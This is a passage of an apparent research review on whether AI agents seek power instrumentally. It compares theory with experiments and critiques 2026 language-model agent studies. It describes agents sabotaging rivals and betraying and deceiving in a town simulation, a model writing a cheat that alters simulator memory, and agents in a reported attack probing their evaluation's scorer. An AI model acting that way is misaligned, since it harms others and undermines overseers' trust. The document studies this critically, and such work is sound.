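Thorstad's last objection is to drawing conclusions about an agent from what holds under most reassignments of its values. He argues that training doesn't select a reward function at random, just as upbringing and experience don't shape a person's values at random. A person who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had these values swapped, but it isn't luck that the person isn't a robber.

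Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some reassignments are more likely than others to be specified in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems have random goals, but adds that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Both replies are reasonable when we don't know an agent's goals. But neither gives a reason to expect 75% rather than 25% in a particular environment, which is the kind of prediction an experiment could check.

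Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that removing others can close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. In the campfire world, for example, an agent that drove its trading partner away would have lost the option to trade with it.

### Matching the predictions to experiments

Several of these predictions have some experimental counterpart, but the match is often loose.

| Prediction | Closest experiment | How well it tests the prediction |
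|---|---|---|
| Most reward functions favour reaching more end states | XLand agents with many different goals tagged players holding objects they needed | Poorly; the goals all came from a designed set, and nobody counted reachable outcomes |
| An agent needs no rival to acquire useful things | Lone agents shielded a cylinder with boxes and sealed themselves into caves | Partly; each result used a reward that a designer had chosen |
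| Patience makes it more valuable to control others | Agents in Gathering were more aggressive at higher discount factors | Fairly well for the direction, but in one game with one reward |
| Agents avoid being switched off | Crafter agents sheltered at night | Poorly; the game directly rewarded them for health |
| Power gets scarcer as players approach equilibrium in a constant-sum game | None of the hide-and-seek runs measured this | Not tested |
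| Optimal agents gather resources at others' expense | Agents in the commons game did better by tagging, whatever the others did | Partly; the agents were not optimal, and picking apples was always the goal |

Researchers could test the scarcity prediction with policies saved during ordinary hide-and-seek training. At each stage, they would freeze the saved hiders and train new seekers against them, then freeze the saved seekers and train new hiders. The two new teams' scores estimate how much each side could have achieved. If the sum of these scores shrank towards zero as training went on, power would have become scarcer in the sense that Stavrianos and Turner define. The sum might rise for a while whenever one side found a strategy that the other had not yet learned to counter.

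Testing the central prediction requires many reward functions in one environment, such as the two-door world. Researchers could train 40 agents there, each with newly drawn rewards for the rooms, and count how many took the right door. If the true rate were 75%, the probability that at least 27 agents would take it is about 90%. If both doors were equally likely, that probability would be about 2%.

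Competent learners should find the best room in such a small world, so a result near 75% would be unsurprising. Moving rooms B, C and D progressively further away would be more informative. The best door for a very patient agent would stay the same, and researchers could calculate it exactly for each reward function, so any fall in the share of agents that went right would measure how often training had failed to find that door. Adding a second learner that could lock the right-hand door would then show whether a rival raised that share again or lowered it further.

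## Resource seeking by language-model agents in shared environments

Baker and colleagues' hiders started from random parameters, so they had to learn from the game itself that a box can block a doorway. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human text, which includes stories about sieges, survival manuals, video game guides and, very probably, articles about hide-and-seek agents. If such a model drags a panel across a doorway within a few games, it may have learned what a barricade is for from that text, so its speed does not show that the game created the strategy.

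A language model's prior knowledge mainly affects whether it discovers a strategy, not whether the strategy is worthwhile. Experiments with language models are therefore poor evidence about which conditions help agents discover tools or shelter during training. They can still provide evidence about incentives if researchers change only how useful an object is, because the model has the same prior knowledge in both versions. Even then, a model may respond to a shortage as the people in its training text did, whether or not that helps it in the game.

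Researchers also often keep the model's weights fixed, so the agent's behaviour changes only because the text it receives changes, for example when it gets notes on earlier games. Such an agent has an instruction and usually a score, but no reward that shapes its policy. Applying the first part of the test for instrumental acquisition therefore requires reading the prompt as well as the scoring rules. If the prompt tells the agent to gather cash, doing so is its task, not instrumental acquisition. If the prompt lists robbery among the available actions, a robbery is only weak evidence that the agent came up with the idea.

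### Hide-and-seek with written playbooks

Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGarten*, replayed hide-and-seek with GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, and describe no training of its weights. One hider prepares the scene, then hands control to one seeker. Neither agent receives object coordinates. Each sees first-person video, which a separate neural network generates from the simulator's geometry, and acts by writing short Python programs that move it around or handle objects.

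The agents learn through playbooks, collections of short notes that start empty. After each round of five games, each side reviews its own programs and what it saw, works out what went wrong and adds notes. It reads the accumulated notes in the next round.

| Strategy | Self-play training at OpenAI | Language model with playbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders build a shelter | About 25 million episodes | By round 4, or at most 20 games |
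| Seekers use a ramp | About 100 million episodes | By round 10, or at most 50 games |

Chi and colleagues present this in their abstract as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, comparing 4 rounds with millions. In the body of the paper they say, more accurately, that the numbers do not give a direct ratio of sample efficiency. The language model's count excludes all of its pretraining, while OpenAI's count includes all of its agents' learning. The games also differ, since a language-model agent can carry out a whole plan with one program, while OpenAI's agents chose every small movement separately.

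The two columns also use different standards for when a strategy has appeared. OpenAI's figures mark when averages over many games changed. Chi and colleagues illustrate their result with individual games from a single recorded run. If individual games counted, OpenAI's hiders would have needed far fewer than 25 million episodes. In the earlier invented example with long boxes, even hiders that moved at random completed a shelter once in every 1,000 games.

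The shelters appeared only after a delay, but if knowing about barricades were enough, the hiders could have built one in the first round. Chi and colleagues think the agents already had the concepts and had to learn how to carry them out with this body and these objects. In one game, for example, a seeker leapt from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. On this account, the agents learned how to build and climb from the playbooks, and already had the reasons for doing so from pretraining.

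Chi and colleagues report no run without the playbooks, so how much the playbooks contributed is uncertain. Even a hider that forgot everything between games would have 20 chances to build a shelter. The researchers used the same procedure in four other worlds, with one episode per round, and the final score was better than the first in all four. But progress was uneven. An agent driving a wheel loader in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 in successive rounds, so luck may explain part of the improvement.

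The strategies that Chi and colleagues describe all involve using an object. They list no hider that took the ramps away, although that was the clearest case of denying seekers an object in the original game. They publish the instructions for the other four worlds but not for hide-and-seek, so readers cannot check how much the agents were told about panels and ramps. The earlier idea of boxes that seekers can see through would also be a useful test here, if applied to panels that look solid to the hiders. Hiders that learned from their games should stop building after a few rounds, while hiders that relied on what they already knew about walls might continue.

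### Fewer jobs for the same agents

Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, varied scarcity directly. They put five small language models, with fixed weights, into an economy where thinking costs energy. Generating T tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, costs

0.015·T·√S

where S is the size of the model. A thousand tokens cost 30 energy for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. On each of 30 simulated days, an agent can attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle. The jobs are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 energy, depending on their difficulty, and agents that solve the same job share the reward. An agent with no energy left shuts down until another agent donates some.

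The agents were prompted to stay active and, in the competitive version, to maximise their own energy. Collecting energy was therefore the task itself, like picking apples in Gathering. Only what the agents did to one another could be evidence of instrumental behaviour.

Hansen and colleagues expected the agents to struggle when they cut the number of jobs from 12 a day to 6. The results in the competitive version were mixed:

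| Model | Days active, 12 jobs | Days active, 6 jobs | Energy earned per unit spent, 12 jobs | Energy earned per unit spent, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (size 4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.39 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (size 4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (size 4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-8B (size 8) | 14.0 | 9.2 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (size 9) | 5.2 | 7.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

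The three small models survived every run with either number of jobs. With fewer jobs, one of the two larger models shut down sooner and the other lasted slightly longer. With only five runs per setting and large differences between runs, both changes could be noise. In a cooperative version, where the goal was to maximise the group's energy, two of the small models became more efficient with fewer jobs. Hansen and colleagues tentatively suggest that a shorter list of jobs takes less thought and so uses less energy.

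The cut also created little scarcity, because each agent can attempt only one job a day and six jobs are still enough for five agents. Only the hard jobs, which were the best ones, ran short when their number fell from four to two. In the worked example for Gathering, an agent gained nothing from removing a rival once both could pick at full speed, and this economy was close to that situation. Three jobs for five agents would have been a stronger test of scarcity.

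In a separate experiment, agents could also sabotage a job using 10 energy, so that anyone who attempted it got no reward. Only one model did this, four times in total, all in the competitive version. This is weak evidence of restraint, because agents had little to gain from sabotage. It used up the agent's action for the day, so the agent could not do a job itself, and it received none of the lost reward. There were also 12 jobs a day, so rivals still had 11 others. Hansen and colleagues did not test sabotage with the shorter job list, where spoiling one of the two hard jobs would have hurt rivals more.

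The agents did show subtler signs of self-serving behaviour. Before choosing their actions, they recommended actions to one another. In the competitive version, they more often recommended the same job to several rivals while leaving themselves out, which would make those rivals split a reward if they followed the advice. This could be a way to reduce competition for other jobs, or careless planning by small models. Comparing each agent's recommendations with its written reasoning would help distinguish these explanations, although that reasoning need not reflect what caused its choice.

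The wording of the goal had a larger effect than the number of jobs. With 12 jobs, no agent in the competitive version donated energy. When the prompt asked the agents to maximise the group's energy instead, Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its actions on donations and shut down in two of the five runs, despite an instruction to survive. Most donations went to the two larger models, which used energy less efficiently.

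### Agents told to value power

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, changed the values in the prompt while keeping the environment the same. They simulated a town of 25 residents, all copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, again with fixed weights. Each resident starts with seven to nine units of cash and needs about one a day to live. Residents earn cash by working in one of three factories, which together can produce 25 units a day if they have enough workers.

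A factory with n workers operates at a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6))) of its capacity. If the factories had equal capacities and the 25 residents spread out evenly, each factory would run at about 67% and each resident would earn about 0.67 a day, a third less than a resident needs. Unless some residents die or the residents merge factories, their savings run down in a few weeks. The town is short of resources from the start, but Zhang and colleagues held this shortage constant, so their results do not show how scarcity affects behaviour.

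The rules also make robbery attractive. A resident can attack another, and the chance of success depends on the difference in their cash. If the attack succeeds, the victim disappears and the attacker takes everything, and if it fails, nothing happens. A resident with 8 units that attacks another with 8 units succeeds half the time, for an expected gain of 4 units, or about four days of living costs. The attacker can only lose out later, for example if others retaliate or a factory loses a worker it needed.

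The researchers used another model, GPT-5, to label what the residents did. Two of its seven categories are relevant here:

- **Power-seeking** covers actions aimed mainly at gaining control, influence or a surplus beyond what short-term survival requires, such as attacking someone when already well supplied.
- **Self-preservation** covers actions aimed mainly at avoiding imminent death, starvation or the loss of a factory, such as attacking someone to get enough cash to survive.

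The same attack can count as power-seeking or self-preservation, depending on how much cash the attacker has and why it acts. This distinction is useful in principle, since an agent that takes more than it needs soon is closer to the hoarding in surf defence than one that steals to get through the day. It is hard to apply in practice because an agent can give both motives at once. In the paper's example of power-seeking, the resident writes that more cash would increase its influence and ensure its survival. In the example of self-preservation, the resident wants cash to survive and to increase its strength. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 labelled stretches of play by hand and found no errors, but they do not report whether people who had not seen the labels would have chosen the same ones.

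Prompting agents to value power increased power-seeking and betrayal more than prompting them with any other value. The prompt began "You value power and control over resources, people, and outcomes." Its correlation with the frequency of both betrayal and deception was 0.87. For a prompt to reject power, the correlations were −0.87 with betrayal and −0.97 with deception. These correlations measure how consistently the prompts and the behaviour varied together, not how many extra betrayals each prompt caused.

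Zhang and colleagues' prompts make it hard to accept their claim that the behaviour emerged autonomously. They base the claim on having changed only the agents' values, without giving further instructions or personas. But the prompts told every resident that more cash raises its chances of defeating others in attacks, and listed attacking others to seize their cash as a possible action. The sample messages included an invitation to join an attack, and the template told residents, in capital letters, not to act out of character. A resident that was also told to pursue dominance is therefore following instructions when it robs someone.

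The residents that received no value prompt are more informative, since they had the same opportunity to rob others. The study's measure of social capital, which amounts to the share of cooperative acts among all acts of cooperation and betrayal, was about 0.9 without a value prompt and 0.7 with the power prompt. Without a value prompt, GPT-4o thus cooperated about nine times for each betrayal, even though a failed attack carried no penalty. The incentive alone did not make betrayal common, perhaps because the developers had already trained the model to be helpful and harmless.

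The labels somewhat understate how hostile the town was. An attack on a stranger does not count as a betrayal, because there was no agreement to break, and a proposal for a joint attack counts as cooperation. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the power prompt was associated with more cooperation as well as more betrayal, with a correlation of 0.67. Counting joint attacks as cooperation may explain this, since residents that want power have good reason to recruit allies for a raid.

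### Writing code for Gathering

Language models can also write a policy instead of acting as one. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write Python programs for a ten-player version of Gathering, in which apples take 25 steps to reappear and removed players also stay out for 25 steps. After each trial, the model receives its program and the results and writes an improved version. It does this three times, with no change to its weights.

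In some runs, the model received only the average reward. In a representative program from these runs, each player first looks for apples in its own vertical strip of the map. A player also fires if a shot would remove a rival, turns to line up such a shot, chases wounded rivals up to eight squares away, and flees when one more hit would remove it. In other runs, the model also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. A representative program from those runs assigns each square to the player that can reach it first, and no player fires.

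The incentive for fighting here differs from the one behind the similar-looking aggression that Leibo and colleagues found in trained agents. All ten players run the same program, and the model was instructed to maximise the average reward per player. Apples reappear on a fixed timer, so removing a player cannot increase the supply and can only shift apples from one copy of the program to another, while aiming wastes steps. The combat rules therefore fail the second part of the test, because they do not raise the return that the model was asked to maximise.

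The combat rules more likely came from the prompt. It names the Gathering game, describes it as a social dilemma, and explains that the beam temporarily removes rivals. It also supplies functions for finding opponents and aiming at them, including one called "exploitative_action". These details could cue a model trained on text about Gathering to treat the game as a fight over apples. The peaceful programs may also have come from the model's input, which included a definition of peace as the absence of aggressive beaming.

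The choice of feedback hardly affected the harvest. Apples grow in about 120 places, so the players can together collect at most about 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's programs collected 4.58 with the reward alone and 4.59 with the extra measures, both about 95% of the maximum. Claude's collected 3.47 and 3.53. Dividing up the map seems to have been useful in itself, because it kept players from walking towards the same apple, and it did not require players to keep each other out of their areas.

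A test of exclusion would need a separate model to write each player's program, with each model trying to maximise only its own player's reward. Gallego mentions different programs for different players as future work. An additional experiment in the paper shows that exclusion can raise a player's reward when players run different programs. It uses Cleanup, a related game in which apples grow only if players keep a river clean. Gallego asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find ways of cheating, and one of its programs altered the simulator's memory so that rivals stayed out of the game indefinitely. Against nine players that walked to the nearest apple, this raised the cheater's reward from 17 to 103. This shows that the model could find a way to gain by excluding others when asked to cheat, but not that it would do so unprompted. Gallego found no evidence of such cheating in the ordinary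 runs.

### Separating the environment from prior knowledge

Events outside controlled studies are even harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face and reported in August that the behaviour of the OpenAI agents responsible seemed mainly aimed at understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked. But without comparison runs that changed one condition at a time, nobody can tell which condition caused the attack.

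In a controlled study, researchers could measure how often a language model takes or blocks resources before any training in the game. They would then train its weights by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for food, and measure the same behaviour again. The change in behaviour would be the effect of the training. The self-play runs in *SPIRAL* show that such training is feasible in principle.

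The prompt should describe every action in neutral terms and give no examples of attacks. Objects with invented names and unfamiliar effects would also help, because the model could not recall their uses from human text. Suppose an object called a "dax" keeps other players away from food in one version of the game and attracts them in another. A model that learned from the game should collect daxes in the first version and leave them alone in the second.

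Researchers could then train some copies of one model alone, some with fixed rivals and some with learning rivals, a comparison missing from hide-and-seek. If every copy received the same amount of training, pretraining alone could not explain a difference in how often they collected daxes. Varying the food supply, as in Gathering, would show whether scarcity changed the result.
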